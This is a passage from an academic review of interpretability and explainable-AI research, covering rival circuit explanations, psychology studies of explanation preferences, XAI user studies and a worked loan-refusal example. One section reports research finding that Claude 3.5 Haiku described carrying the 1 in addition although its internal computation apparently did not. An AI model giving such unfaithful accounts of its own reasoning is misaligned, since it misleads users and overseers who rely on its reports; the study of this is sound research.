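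Chen and colleagues conclude that the network has many mechanisms for the task and that none is privileged. But their figures suggest that the first two sets are less independent than they look. When the researchers removed the first set, the remaining network still contained more than 90% of the second set but was right only 46% of the time. Either the 96 shared connections are vital to both sets, or other connections interfere with the second set unless they are removed too. Either way, a set's performance alone doesn't reliably show what it does in the whole network.

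They also found three connections that alone gave the right name 87% of the time. Removing any one of these from the full network made almost no difference, but removing any two reduced accuracy to about 31%. As with the "or" rule, a part can matter even though removing it alone has no effect. But the three are not indispensable. When the researchers treated the two possible orders of the names as separate tasks, they found accurate sets of connections for each order that included none of the three.

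Some rival circuits do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models for a simple copying task, using common words for some and rare words for others. The circuits looked different, but connections found with one group of words also helped with the others, and in all but the smallest model the connections shared by most groups achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers checked that their tests could detect a real difference by applying them to small networks that had learned two distinct rules. The copying circuits apparently differed because the search had made different choices among interchangeable connections, not because the models copied rare words in a special way.

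Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, got a less reassuring result for GPT-2 and the task with names. Mahale tried 15,840 combinations of settings drawn from published software, and 7,561 produced a usable circuit. Mahale converted each circuit into a standard statement of the kind a company might file under the European Union's AI Act, listing the layers mainly responsible and the number of components. Pairs of circuits led to different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement attributed the behaviour to early layers, and the next most common attributed it to late ones.

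Part of this disagreement is due to size, since the first statement described large circuits and the second small ones. But when Mahale compared circuits of equal size, looking only at their layers, 27% of pairs still disagreed. The circuits' behaviour also agreed only about as often as chance would predict.

These results do not contradict those of Makou and colleagues, who kept the method fixed and varied the words. But they give only limited support to pluralism, because two circuits that behave differently on the same sentence can't both reproduce what the model does with it. Many of the different explanations that Mahale found are therefore probably incomplete or wrong.

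*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) gives examples of both legitimate plurality and error. In one study, three small language models answered questions that require two steps, such as going from *The Lion King* to its hero, Simba, and then to the villain, Scar. Yavuz selected 12 neurons for each question and gave them the values they have when the model is asked only for the first step. This often changed the answer from "Scar" to "Simba". For the questions where it worked, Yavuz's tests of all 4,096 combinations of the 12 neurons showed that separate groups could sometimes each change the answer, so explanations that name different neurons can both be true. This happened for 3 of 10 questions in one model, 7 of 10 in another and 7 of 8 in the third.

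In the other study, setting 12 neurons to zero reduced a model's preference for the right capital city by 27%, while setting random neurons to zero had almost no effect. Giving the 12 neurons the values they had for other capitals also had almost no effect, because those values hardly vary from question to question. The neurons matter to the answer roughly as a battery matters to a calculator's answer. Saying that they represent a capital such as Paris would therefore be a mistake rather than an alternative explanation.

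### Is there a right level of description?

Other explanations of a network differ because they describe it at different scales. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* points out that accounts in terms of neurons, learned features and circuits are not mutually exclusive. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports another kind of account, in which researchers in the 1990s described some networks as machines that move between a limited number of states as they read a sentence.

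Yao borrows three levels from the neuroscientist David Marr: the task a system performs, the process it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the process. For the question about August, we could say that Llama works out dates, that it adds and then converts the sum, or that 28 neurons in layer 18 combine positions on circles. All three can be true. Yao argues that the lower levels do not make the higher ones redundant, just as we need not describe electrons to explain a computer program. The explanation that Llama adds also applies to questions about weekdays and hours, unlike a list of activations for one question.

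*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) criticises researchers who look for the "One True Decomposition" of a network. It argues that no level is the only one that counts as mechanistic, and that people may need several models for different purposes. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) argues formally that if an interpretation is a simplified description at a chosen level, it cannot be unique, because choosing another level gives another interpretation.

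Kästner and Crook, who object to piecemeal methods, put more weight on mechanistic explanation. The failures on "twenty months after October" partly support them, because the wrong answer alone does not show that the model often computed the right sum. But even if explaining a network requires looking inside it, several descriptions of what is there, at different levels, may be correct.

The harder disagreement is about rival explanations at the same level. Méloux and colleagues suggest that people could accept several explanations if each helps them predict and control the network. They compare this with classical mechanics, which has two formulations that posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes a similar attitude, inspired by van Fraassen, that lets researchers use internal features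 without claiming that these are the model's real concepts.

Explanations that fit existing observations equally well may lead to different predictions about new cases. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns of this and adds that researchers are more likely to find a spurious explanation when they have more candidates to search through. Knowing only one of two correct explanations can also be risky. For example, an engineer might disable a circuit to stop a model from giving dangerous instructions, but the model may still give them if another circuit can do the same job.

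Méloux and colleagues doubt that simplicity is enough to narrow down the explanations, since it seems arbitrary to reject an entirely different explanation for having one more neuron. They see more promise in requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states and to justify whatever it leaves out, which should exclude some circuits that succeed only when the rest of the network is missing. They also favour testing an explanation in several ways. *Causality is Key* recommends describing all the explanations that fit and working out what further evidence would distinguish them.

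### Training, task and stated reasons

Describing a network's mechanism does not explain why the network has it. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that mechanistic interpretability has mostly described what networks learn, not how and why the mechanisms form. Goodfire suggests that Llama uses addition to answer questions about months because training rewards it for reusing its limited number of parameters on similar tasks. This is plausible, but the experiments on the finished model do not test it. Researchers could test it by training models of different sizes and checking whether the larger ones reuse addition less.

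Training data can also explain particular answers. If Claude's shortcut from Dallas to Austin comes from sentences in its training data, those sentences are part of the reason for its answer. This explanation is compatible with an account of how the shortcut works, just as the history of how lungs evolved is compatible with an account of how they work. Including this data makes an explanation more complete but harder to use.

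We can also explain an answer by the task the model was trained on. Llama learned to predict text, and text about dates usually gets the months right, so it answers "February". This helps to explain why the model is usually right, but it would do so equally well if the model moved round a circle. It doesn't explain why the model fails on "twenty months after October".

Finally, a language model can explain its own answers. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got this, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. Its internal features suggested instead that one pathway estimated the sum as near 92, while another used the memorised fact that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. Together these gave 95.

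The model's statement is a good explanation of why 36 + 59 is 95, and a teacher could use it. But it appears to be unfaithful as an account of how the model reached its answer, since the tracing revealed no such procedure. Pluralism doesn't make it a legitimate alternative to the full account, because carrying the 1 is a step that the model apparently doesn't take. "The answer ends in 5 because the numbers end in 6 and 9" would be a legitimate alternative, since it describes a step that the model does take, even though it leaves out the estimate.

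The tracing is incomplete, so it can't entirely rule out that the model also carried the 1 somewhere else. One sum also can't show how often stated reasons are unfaithful, although Lindsey and colleagues write that a model's written reasoning often misrepresents what happens inside it. They attribute the mismatch here to training. The model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, mostly from people, and learned to add in a separate process that nobody designed step by step.

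## Do people need different explanations for different tasks?

Claude's explanation that it adds by carrying the 1 would probably satisfy most people who asked, although it appears to be unfaithful to how the model calculates. A complete record of the model's calculations would be faithful but useless to almost everyone. Whether an explanation is correct is a separate question from whether it helps somebody. People could need different explanations even if these were all extracts from a single complete one, and a phenomenon could have several correct explanations even if everyone preferred the same one.

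The claim that different explanations help different people is empirical, and psychologists were studying people's preferences among explanations before most of today's XAI methods existed.

### When people accept a functional explanation

Lombrozo and Carey (2006), in *Functional explanation and the function of explanation*, investigated when people accept a function as the answer to a why-question. They started from the philosopher Larry Wright's theory that a function explains a feature only if the feature exists because it performs that function. For example, seeing explains why we have eyes because eyes spread through the population by enabling animals to see. On this theory, functional explanations are a kind of causal explanation.

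In the first experiment, 36 Harvard students each read three short stories. One was about Sally, who owns a park where tourists picnic in caves. In one version, she enlarges the caves so that they echo more loudly. In another, tourists prefer large caves because of the echoes. Sally knows nothing about the echoes, but she notices the preference and enlarges all the caves. In the last version, she enlarges them by accident while making them safer. The students then said whether "because larger caves produce audible echoes" was a good answer to the question of why Sally's caves are large.

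For stories of deliberate design, 86% accepted the functional explanation. Acceptance fell to 50% when the effect had played a part without anyone intending it, and to 17% for accidents. It did not differ significantly between stories about artefacts, parts of animals and natural objects like caves.

In the design stories, 89% of the students also accepted that the feature was there because its maker wanted it, and all of them accepted that it was there because of what the maker had done. The students evidently accepted several explanations of one fact readily, as type II pluralism would suggest, although all three answers may just describe parts of one causal history.

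The 50% figure is a problem for Wright's theory, because the echoes help to cause the enlargement whether or not Sally knows about them. The students might have missed this. But when Lombrozo and Carey gave 32 students two stories of this type, 81% of the answers recognised that the feature would probably not be there without its useful effect, while only 53% accepted the functional explanation.

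Lombrozo and Carey concluded that people also want the process to follow a general pattern. They tested this with 72 people. Half read a single story in which the effect mattered but nobody intended it, and the rest first read about two similar events. The functional explanation was accepted by 58% of the first group (21 of 36) and 81% of the second (29 of 36). Repeating accident stories produced no such increase, so mentioning functions more often was not enough. But acceptance of the mechanistic explanation was also higher in the second group, at 97% compared with 75%, so the extra stories may have made people readier to accept any relevant answer.

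According to Lombrozo and Carey, explanations serve to pick out information that people can reuse to predict or change other cases. If so, the explanation someone prefers should depend on what they expect to do next.

### Does the task change which explanation people prefer?

Chin-Parker and Bradner (2010), in *Background shifts affect explanatory style*, showed people a video clip of a sequence of events and asked them to explain what they saw. Changing the background conditions affected how often people gave mechanistic and functional explanations, but not how highly they rated explanations they were given.

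This fits van Fraassen's idea that context selects the relevance relation. But as Vasilyeva, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo (2017) point out in *Contextual utility affects the perceived quality of explanations*, changing the background also changed what the participants knew. People who know different things may give different explanations even if they want the same kind.

Vasilyeva and colleagues therefore kept the facts the same and varied only the task. They described 16 imaginary organisms and objects to 412 people recruited online. One was the glenta, a sea microorganism with light-seeking receptors that make it rise by day to the surface, where it replenishes its oxygen. Participants rated an explanation of why a glenta rises on a scale from 1 (very bad) to 9 (very good). The explanation cited the receptors (mechanistic), the oxygen (functional) or just the fact that it is a glenta and glentas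 rise. Some participants got a circular explanation.

Most participants also knew they would have to predict whether a new organism had the same property. Some would learn whether the new organism shared the original's causes, some whether it shared the original's functions, and some whether it belonged to the same category. The average ratings of the two main kinds of explanation were as follows.

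| Basis for the coming prediction | Mechanistic explanation | Functional explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 7.44 | 6.57 |
| Functions | 6.64 | 7.49 |
| Category | 7.46 | 7.27 |

People preferred mechanistic explanations when they expected to reason from causes, and functional ones when they expected to reason from functions. The last row suggests that this was more because the competing task made an explanation seem worse than because the matching task made it seem better. Mechanistic explanations did just as well with people who expected to reason from categories as with those who expected to reason from causes.

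People's task had only a small effect on how they rated the different kinds of explanation. Vasilyeva and colleagues measured this effect by partial eta squared, the share of the variation in ratings that a factor accounts for after excluding variation due to other factors. It was 0.04 for the interaction between task and kind of explanation, and 0.77 for the kind of explanation alone. Whatever their task, people thought that circular explanations were very bad and that "because it's a glenta" was not very good.

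A second experiment, with 496 people, tested whether the task had merely changed the contrast that participants had in mind. Participants imagined being a museum assistant who works out how to group the exhibits, what produces their features, or what the features are for. Each question stated its contrast, for instance why a refrigerator gets colder when food is close to spoiling rather than staying at the same temperature. The preference for matching explanations was weaker (0.024) but still significant for mechanistic and functional explanations. This is some evidence for van Fraassen's view that relevance is a separate part of the question, and against the view that the contrast settles which explanation is wanted. However, the researchers excluded another 317 people who failed a memory check, so the result may hold only for people who read carefully.

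In the third experiment, 246 people read about eight objects. Some learned from a guessing game that either causes or functions were the better guide to an object's other features. Mechanistic explanations scored 7.97 among people who had learned that causes were useful and 6.78 among those who had learned that functions were useful. Ratings of functional explanations hardly differed between these two groups. Other participants played a game that drew attention to causes or functions without making them useful, and this had no significant effect on ratings. The difference between the two games' effects was not quite significant, so it is not certain that usefulness matters more than attention.

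Participants in these experiments rated how *good* an explanation was, and were told not to rate its truth. At the end of the second experiment, Vasilyeva and colleagues also asked how probable the explanations were, and found no sign that the task affected the answers. So people's tasks seem to influence which explanation they want without changing what they believe, which is how pluralists should hope context works.

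But the experiments don't show that people performed their tasks better with the explanations they preferred. *Explanation and inference* (Lombrozo and Gwynne, 2014) comes closer by studying how explanations affect later inferences. People who explained a property by its function were more likely to expect it in other things with the same function. The link between explaining a property by its mechanism and expecting it in things with the same parts was weaker. All participants had the same information, so the explanation changed which information they used.

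One explanation also influenced the next. When people explained living things, 58% of their answers were purely functional after experimenters had steered them towards a functional explanation, compared with 41% after a mechanistic one. This effect was also small (0.03), but it suggests how a correct explanation could be unhelpful. For example, a doctor who hears only what an organ is for may be slower to think of how it can fail.

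### Can people predict what a model will do?

For a long time, researchers rarely tested XAI methods on people. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced an XAI method at one of twelve major computer science conferences. Only about one in five included a study with users, and one in three offered only convincing-looking examples as evidence.

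Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal's *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) applies a more demanding test. Someone who understands a model should be able to predict its outputs, so Hase and Bansal measured whether explanations improved people's predictions. They used one model that classified film reviews as positive or negative and another that predicted from tabular data whether a person had a high income.

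Hase and Bansal compared LIME with four other methods. One finds a rule that is enough to keep the model's output the same, such as the presence of certain words. Another shows, step by step, how an input would have to change before the output changed. The third, which they developed, compares the input with a typical example from the training data. The last combines all of these.

There were two tests. In *forward simulation*, participants studied examples with explanations and then predicted the model's outputs for new inputs without explanations. Withholding them matters because an explanation can give away the answer. For instance, a list of words that count towards a positive review reveals the output even to someone who has learned nothing about the model. In *counterfactual simulation*, participants saw an input, its output and an explanation, and then predicted what the model would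 do if the input were slightly different.

Few methods clearly helped. LIME improved predictions about the income model, and the method based on typical examples helped with counterfactual simulation. No method clearly improved performance on both tests for film reviews. Five methods, two models and two tests make 20 combinations, so even if no method worked, we would expect about one combination to reach statistical significance by chance.

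LIME helped with tables but not with reviews, possibly because a table has the same few columns for everyone. A person who learns that education raises the estimate for one case can apply this to the next, whereas a word that mattered in one review may not appear in another. If this is right, a method's usefulness depends on whether people can apply its output to new cases, much as Lombrozo and Carey thought about explanations in general.

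### What people already know

Prior knowledge also seems to matter. In *Are Explanations Helpful?* (2021), Xinru Wang and Ming Yin compared four types of explanation in two tasks that people did with a model's advice. One was to predict whether a criminal defendant would reoffend, which most people have some ideas about. The other was to predict what type of trees cover a piece of land from facts about its terrain, which few people know how to do.

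The explanations showed how important each feature was to the model overall, how much each feature contributed to the current prediction, which similar cases the model had been trained on, or what change would have reversed the prediction. Wang and Yin looked for three benefits that a good explanation should provide: helping people understand the model, recognise when it is uncertain, and rely on it when it is right but not when it is wrong.

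For the forest task, many of the explanations provided none of these benefits. For the task about defendants, explanations of how much each feature contributed did better than the others. Someone with an opinion about whether previous convictions matter can compare it with how much they contributed to the model's prediction, but someone who has no idea how soil or elevation affects trees can't make that comparison. Pathologists also need background knowledge to use heatmaps.

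Explanations helped least where people most needed help, which counts against the hope that they will make up for a lack of expertise. The result also differs from the one about glentas, where changing the task reversed the order of the two main kinds of explanation. Wang and Yin mainly found a difference in *whether* explanations helped, which is not evidence that people who know less need a different type.

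In *The Who in XAI* (2024), Upol Ehsan and colleagues compared people with and without a background in AI. The participants watched three robots explain their actions. One gave reasons in ordinary language, another described its actions in ordinary language without giving reasons, and the third displayed the numbers it used to choose its actions, without saying what they meant.

Both groups trusted the numbers more than they should have, for different reasons. People with an AI background associated numbers with logical reasoning and thought they could use them to diagnose faults. Some people without that background took numbers they could not understand as a sign of intelligence. Each group also found uses for explanations that the designers had not intended. Designers therefore can't safely assume how people will interpret an explanation just from knowing whether they are experts, and expertise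 does not reliably stop people from reading too much into one.

The same person may want different amounts of explanation in different scenarios. *Empirically Testing Explanation Preferences in Computational Argumentation* studies explanations built from arguments for and against a conclusion. About a third of participants consistently used the same number of arguments, while the rest varied the number from one scenario to another. Some people chose short explanations quickly and others took much longer to choose equally short ones, so the time they spent did not indicate how much they wanted to know.

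### Liking an explanation and learning from it

Hase and Bansal asked participants to rate how well each explanation showed why the model gave its output, but these ratings did not predict how much the explanations helped. Although the combined explanations were among the most popular, they did not clearly improve people's predictions. Seeing more information about a model may make people feel that they understand it even when they do not.

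Outside AI, too, people often believe they understand a familiar thing, such as a zip, until they have to explain how it works. Psychologists call this the "illusion of explanatory depth". Tests like Hase and Bansal's are useful because they make people apply their supposed understanding.

Ratings are especially misleading when the model is bad. If a bank's model refuses an applicant because of her district, a loan officer may prefer a false explanation that cites her low income, since that is a more sensible reason to refuse a loan.

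Nauta and colleagues describe a similar worry among some XAI researchers, who think that user studies favour simple explanations that match people's expectations over those that better reflect the model. When an explanation looks unreasonable, people can't tell just by looking at it whether the fault lies in the model or in the explanation. This is a good objection to using ratings to test faithfulness, but it does not apply to studies that measure whether people can predict the model's outputs, because their predictions are checked against the actual outputs.

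People can successfully predict a model's outputs from an unfaithful explanation. If the district is strongly correlated with income, the officer could predict most refusals from the false explanation. He would be wrong only about well-paid applicants from the district and badly paid ones from elsewhere. A study with few such applicants would make the false explanation look helpful. Researchers therefore need test cases for which the rival explanations imply different outputs.

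People may also want explanations for reasons that have little to do with understanding the model. Chaszczewicz cites a 2019 survey in which clinicians saw explainability as a way to justify their decisions. A doctor may need a reason to give a patient or a colleague, and a plausible but unfaithful explanation could serve that purpose well. The doctor would be satisfied with it, so it would count as a success in a survey of doctors.

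The same danger arises when a language model presents the explanation. *Explainability in Context* (Bello, Bello and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between audiences ranging from developers to bank customers, and proposes using language models to put explanations into words that non-experts can follow. This may well make explanations easier to read, but fluent prose can also make an unfaithful explanation more convincing. Researchers would therefore have to test what readers learn from an explanation as well as whether they like it.

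### Do particular methods suit particular tasks?

To show that different methods suit different tasks, researchers have to find that one method is better for one task and a second method is better for another, and then find the same pattern with other people and other models. Results that vary from task to task are not enough, because one method could be better for every task but by different amounts, in which case everyone should still use that method.

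The experiments on glentas and museums meet part of this standard. In both, the explanation people preferred changed with the task, although the effects were small and were in ratings rather than performance. The results support the view that people want different kinds of explanation for different purposes, but neither experiment involved XAI methods.

Hase and Bansal came closest to finding a match between method and task. LIME helped with the tabular model, and typical examples helped with counterfactual simulation. But one study of two models can't show that this pattern is stable. Wang and Yin found a method that worked relatively well for one task and none that clearly worked for the other. These studies give a designer reason to test a method on the people who will use it, but not enough evidence to choose a method by task alone.

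A more direct experiment could use the bank's rule about income and debt payments. For several refused applicants, half the participants would get Shapley values and half would get counterfactual explanations, all of them correct. Within each group, some would have to find the smallest increase in income that would get a new applicant approved, and others would have to work out how heavily the model counts debt relative to income. Counterfactual explanations might be better for the first task and Shapley values for the second. But one method might be better for both, because someone who has worked out the rule can calculate the necessary increase, and someone who has seen enough counterfactuals can work out the rule.

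## How should a method be chosen for a given explanatory problem?

Experiments so far have not shown which XAI method suits which task, so anyone choosing a method must reason from what the explanation is for. Buchholz (2022), in *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, bases this reasoning on the principle that, given an end, people ought to adopt certain means if and only if those means further that end. The ends are mainly epistemic, meaning they concern what someone believes or understands. For example, someone who wants only true beliefs ought to take account of all her evidence.

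In XAI, the means are the methods, which Buchholz calls instruments. The end depends on what needs explaining (the **topic**), who the explanation is for (the **stakeholder**) and why they want it (the **goal**).

What an explanation is about matters when choosing a method, even between two techniques that both produce sentences for a system's users. One technique explains why a classifier assigned a bird photograph to a species by describing visible features that distinguish the species, such as a long white neck. The other explains why a self-driving car is moving forward by drawing on the parts of the scene that its network attended to. An engineer who wants to know what happened inside a network could not rely on the first technique, because its sentences only have to fit the image and the label.

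Knowing the stakeholder is not enough to choose a method either. A loan applicant who knows nothing about machine learning probably wants to hear why her details led to a refusal, and a detailed account of the model's internal processes would not help her. But an applicant interested in machine learning might want both explanations.

The goal can rule out a method that suits the topic and the stakeholder. Buchholz argues that counterfactual explanations can help someone contest a decision but are a poor guide to *recourse*, or getting a better decision, because they ignore how one change in a person's life causes others. Suppose a lender's model uses an applicant's income and her years in her present job. It may be true that she would have got the loan with a higher income and everything else unchanged. But if she changes jobs to earn more, her years in the job drop to zero, and the lender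 may refuse her again.

We have to learn which methods further which ends from the mathematics of the methods or from experiments, because Buchholz's principle does not specify this. The principle is useful in practice mainly because it requires people to state the end precisely before they can call a method suitable. Buchholz complains that neither the European Union's data protection law nor its draft AI Act stated a precise end when requiring transparency.

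### What explains what

Räz has a notation that helps to make the topic precise. It uses five letters for the parts of machine learning: S for the system in the world, D for the data, F for the learned function, M for the model, and O for the optimisation procedure. An arrow runs from what does the explaining to what needs explaining. A saliency map has the type

M → ŷ

where ŷ is a single output. The information bottleneck has the type

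{M, O} → F

The notation shows which explanations cannot be given in a particular situation. Someone who has the trained model but no record of its training cannot give an explanation with O on the left. Someone who can only submit inputs and read the outputs has to feed the function new data D′, so the explanation has the type {D′, F} → F. When researchers use a model to explain something in the world, as in the caffeine study, S belongs on the right.

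A type narrows the choice of method but does not determine it, much as we can know that a mathematical function takes pairs of points to numbers without knowing which function it is.

### From a purpose to the information it requires

Nyrup and Robinson's *Explanatory pragmatism* (2022) proposes a framework for medical AI that starts from the purpose of an explanation. It defines a system as explainable to an audience to the extent that an explainer can give them the information they need to draw the right inferences for a given purpose. One should therefore ask who the audience is, what they have to be able to do, which inferences they need to draw to do it, what information would support those inferences, and who can supply it.

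They apply this to a model that predicts whether patients with brain injuries will regain consciousness within 12 months. Researchers developed it using data from patients at a military hospital in Beijing, and it correctly predicted the outcomes of 88% of patients in a separate set that included people from another hospital. Its predictions could influence decisions about life support. The model is a linear function of nine features, taken from brain scans and a few clinical details, and its developers described it as interpretable.

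Nyrup and Robinson agree about research, where neuroscientists can see what the model relies on and compare it with other studies. But a doctor deciding whether to use the model at a new hospital needs to know whether the same correlations hold there. Activity in one of the brain networks the model relies on also varies with childhood poverty, depression and antidepressants, and nobody knows how far such differences would affect the predictions. A doctor treating a patient whose blood test also points to recovery needs to know whether the test and the model are picking up the same process in the body, since two independent signs would be stronger evidence than one sign measured twice.

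The formula is the same in all three cases, and everybody can read it. The doctors lack knowledge about the brain, and no XAI method could extract that knowledge from the model. Choosing a method is therefore sometimes the wrong response to a request for an explanation.

Nyrup and Robinson list lack of domain knowledge as one of five obstacles. The others are secrecy, an audience that does not know the technical terms, a model too complex to reason about, and features that people have no concepts for. They illustrate the last with a model that predicts traffic jams at a junction from camera images. If it relies on pixels scattered over several cameras, we learn very little from knowing which pixels they are. If the pixels show the turn-off to a road that leads to the junction, the prediction makes sense. If they show a car park across the city, we know what the model relies on but not why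 the car park should matter.

Their framework differs from Buchholz's in that the purposes that count are those of the people discussing whether a system is explainable. These people may disagree about what the audience *should* be able to do, and the audience's own wishes do not settle the disagreement.

Suppose a model predicts that a patient will not wake from a coma, and the relatives ask why. If the only purpose is to help them tell a coherent story about the illness, and they believe in astrology, the definition has the awkward consequence that information about the stars could be a good explanation. Nyrup and Robinson accept this, but reply that people nearly always want the story to be true as well, and that we can criticise anyone who aims only for coherence as paternalistic or manipulative.

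That reply is fair, but it makes the need for truth depend on the purpose, which is risky when the explainer chooses the purpose. A lender that only wanted to calm a refused applicant could count a soothing falsehood as a good explanation. It is safer to require faithfulness whatever the purpose.

### The decisions in order

With that addition, the three accounts suggest the following order of decisions:

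1. Decide who needs the explanation and what they should be able to do with it.
2. State the explanandum and any contrast, and list the parts of the system that are available to explain it.
3. Work out which inferences the person has to draw and what information they need for this. If the missing information is about the world, look for it there.
4. Choose a method that supplies the information in a form the person can use. If the model is simple enough, describe the model itself.
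5. Record the method's settings, such as the comparison group or the measure of distance, before looking at the results.
6. Check the explanation against the model, and then check that people can do what step 1 required.

Designers may have to return to an earlier step. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) recommends a similar sequence, from the context to the design of the explanation to its evaluation. It warns that the design may not fit any existing method, in which case the designers have to change it.

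*Evaluating Explainability*, a framework for AI in medical imaging, proposes four criteria for checks like those in step 6, in a fixed order: consistency, plausibility, fidelity and usefulness. It seems better to test fidelity before plausibility, because a faithful explanation of a bad model may well look implausible. The test of usefulness should measure what people can do with the explanation, not how highly they rate it.

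### One refusal and three people who ask about it

Suppose a lender uses a rule with two inputs:

score = 2 × income − 3 × missed payments

Income is in tens of thousands of euros, and the lender approves anyone who scores at least 5. An applicant who earns 40,000 euros and has missed two payments scores 8 − 6 = 2, so the lender refuses her. The average applicant earns 50,000 euros, has missed one payment and scores 10 − 3 = 7. Feature attribution divides the difference between the two scores as follows:

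income: 2 × (4 − 5) = −2

missed payments: −3 × (2 − 1) = −3

Missed payments therefore account for more of the gap than income does. A counterfactual explanation can also point to them, since with one missed payment instead of two she would have scored 8 − 3 = 5. Both explanations are faithful, but she cannot go back and make a payment she missed. If she wants to know how to get a loan, she needs a counterfactual about something she can still change, which here is her income. If she earned 55,000 euros, 15,000 more than she does now, she would score 11 − 6 = 5. This helps only if the lender still uses the same rule when she applies again.

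If she wants to contest the refusal, she first needs to know what the lender has on file. Suppose she missed only one payment and the second one on file is a clerical error. Her correct score is then 5, and the lender should have approved her. She can now use the counterfactual about missed payments, which was useless as advice, to see that the error caused the refusal.

The developer already knows the rule. She wants to know whether it is a good one and why training gave missed payments a weight of 3. She may find that the training data count a payment as missed if it arrives a day late. To see how much this matters, she could correct the data, retrain the model and compare the weights. An explanation of one refusal might make her suspicious, but it could not answer her question.

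A regulator may want to know whether the lender treats some groups unfairly. The lender applies the same rule to everyone, but the rule might refuse one group far more often than another. To find out, the regulator can run the rule on many test applications. To judge whether a difference is justified, the regulator also needs records of who repaid their loans, because missed payments may predict default better in one group than in the other.

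| Person | Purpose | Type | Information needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Contest the refusal | F → ŷ | The figures on file and how the rule used them |
| Applicant | Get a loan later | F → ŷ | A change she can make: 15,000 euros more income |
| Developer | Improve the rule | {D, O} → F | How the data and training produced the weights |
| Regulator | Compare the treatment of groups | {D′, F} → F | Results for many test applications |

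The applicant's two requests have the same topic, the same stakeholder and the same type in Räz's notation. Only the goal distinguishes them, which supports Buchholz's decision to add it.

### How much guidance is there?

For a rule with two inputs, we can work out by hand the explanation each method would give each person. For a large model we would have to rely on published guidance, and Chaszczewicz concluded in 2023 that there was little of it. Surveys of XAI mostly group methods by technique, and seldom by the problem someone wants to solve, such as debugging a model or making a decision. According to one survey of healthcare, the question of which method to choose "still does not have a definite answer".

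Chaszczewicz describes a decision tree that researchers published for choosing a method to explain graph neural networks, which learn from connected items such as the atoms in a molecule. The tree recommended a method for each type of explanation and each measure of quality. The researchers tried it on a new dataset. Whichever type and measure they chose, the best method was one that did not appear in the tree.

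Evidence from people at work can be just as unstable. Two studies of credit card fraud gave the same group of experts the same problem in slightly different set-ups. One found that a model did better with explanations than without, and the other found no significant difference.

Vermeire, Laugel and colleagues (2021) argue in *How to choose an Explainability Method?* that general guidance is hard to write because people describe their needs in business terms, while developers describe methods by their algorithms. One property of a method can also serve several needs, and one need can depend on several seemingly unrelated properties. Vermeire and colleagues therefore propose recording each method's technical properties on an "identity card" and using a questionnaire to find out what the stakeholder needs. An expert still has to match the two for each case, and should document the reasons for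 the choice and its disadvantages.

Guidance published since 2023 is more specific but still cautious. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) matches types of method to stakeholders in a table of "indicative starting points". It also considers practical limits. LIME, for example, often has to query a model hundreds of times, which may be too slow for someone waiting for an answer. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) organises its recommendations around five questions that people ask about models that analyse tissue images. It adds that the choice also depends on the model's architecture and on whether the explanation is for research, a regulator or a clinic.

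Such guides make it easier to rule out unsuitable methods, but expert recommendations are no substitute for testing. According to *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026), a review of 381 papers on XAI found that only 5% explicitly focused on evaluating methods in more depth. Many people also choose a method without much guidance. In a survey in *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (2026), 20 of 43 respondents gave a method's popularity as a reason for choosing it. Nine had not known which method to choose, and 12 had been unsure how to set its parameters. The survey is too small to support strong conclusions about the field, but popularity is a poor reason for choosing a method regardless.

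According to Chaszczewicz, researchers could either prove that a method is reliable for a particular task or develop a method for one application and test it there. The second seems feasible for the lender, which could plant errors in some refused applicants' files, give the applicants different explanations, and count how many notice the errors. The result might not apply beyond this lender's applicants, but the lender would not need it to.

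### What if the lender chooses the convenient answer?

Means-end reasoning works just as well for a lender that wants to avoid complaints. Suppose the lender tells the applicant only that she would have got the loan with 15,000 euros more income. This is true and useful to her, but she does not learn that the lender has two missed payments on file, so she has no reason to look for the clerical error in that record.

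The lender could also choose a convenient comparison. Suppose the average *approved* applicant earns 65,000 euros, has missed one payment and scores 13 − 3 = 10. Compared with this person, the refused applicant's income contributes 2 × (4 − 6.5) = −5 and her missed payments still contribute −3. Income is now the main reason for the refusal. The lender has misstated nothing, as long as it says whom it is comparing her with.

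In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue that this problem undermines much of the legal case for XAI. They distinguish cooperative contexts, in which everyone wants the most helpful explanation, from adversarial ones, in which the explainer and the recipient have opposed interests. A developer debugging her own model is in a cooperative context, while a bank explaining a refusal to someone who may sue is in an adversarial one. People who expect to deal with each other for years have a reason to be truthful, because false explanations would eventually damage trust. That reason is weaker for the bank, because a refused applicant may ask only once.

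Bordt and colleagues applied four methods to one model's prediction about one person, using a standard income dataset with 12 features, to show how much freedom the explainer has. One version of SHAP assigned a large share of the importance to the first feature, while a counterfactual method assigned the largest share to the ninth. The explainer can also choose the method's parameters and the reference data, and can change the exact boundary between approval and refusal by training the model differently.

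Bordt and colleagues conclude that explanations generated after a decision are unsuitable for adversarial contexts. Part of their argument is that a complicated model generally has no "true internal reason" for a decision. This claim is stronger than they need. The lender's rule is completely transparent, yet several true statements could explain why the applicant was refused. She is at a disadvantage because the lender chooses which of them to give her.

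Their second argument is that an examiner with enough access to the model to check an explanation could usually test the decisions directly, and would then hardly need the explanation. This is convincing in the regulator's case, because the regulator can run thousands of applications through the rule. But the applicant cannot do that, and she still needs to know what to dispute. The regulator's tests could make the explanation she receives more trustworthy without replacing it.

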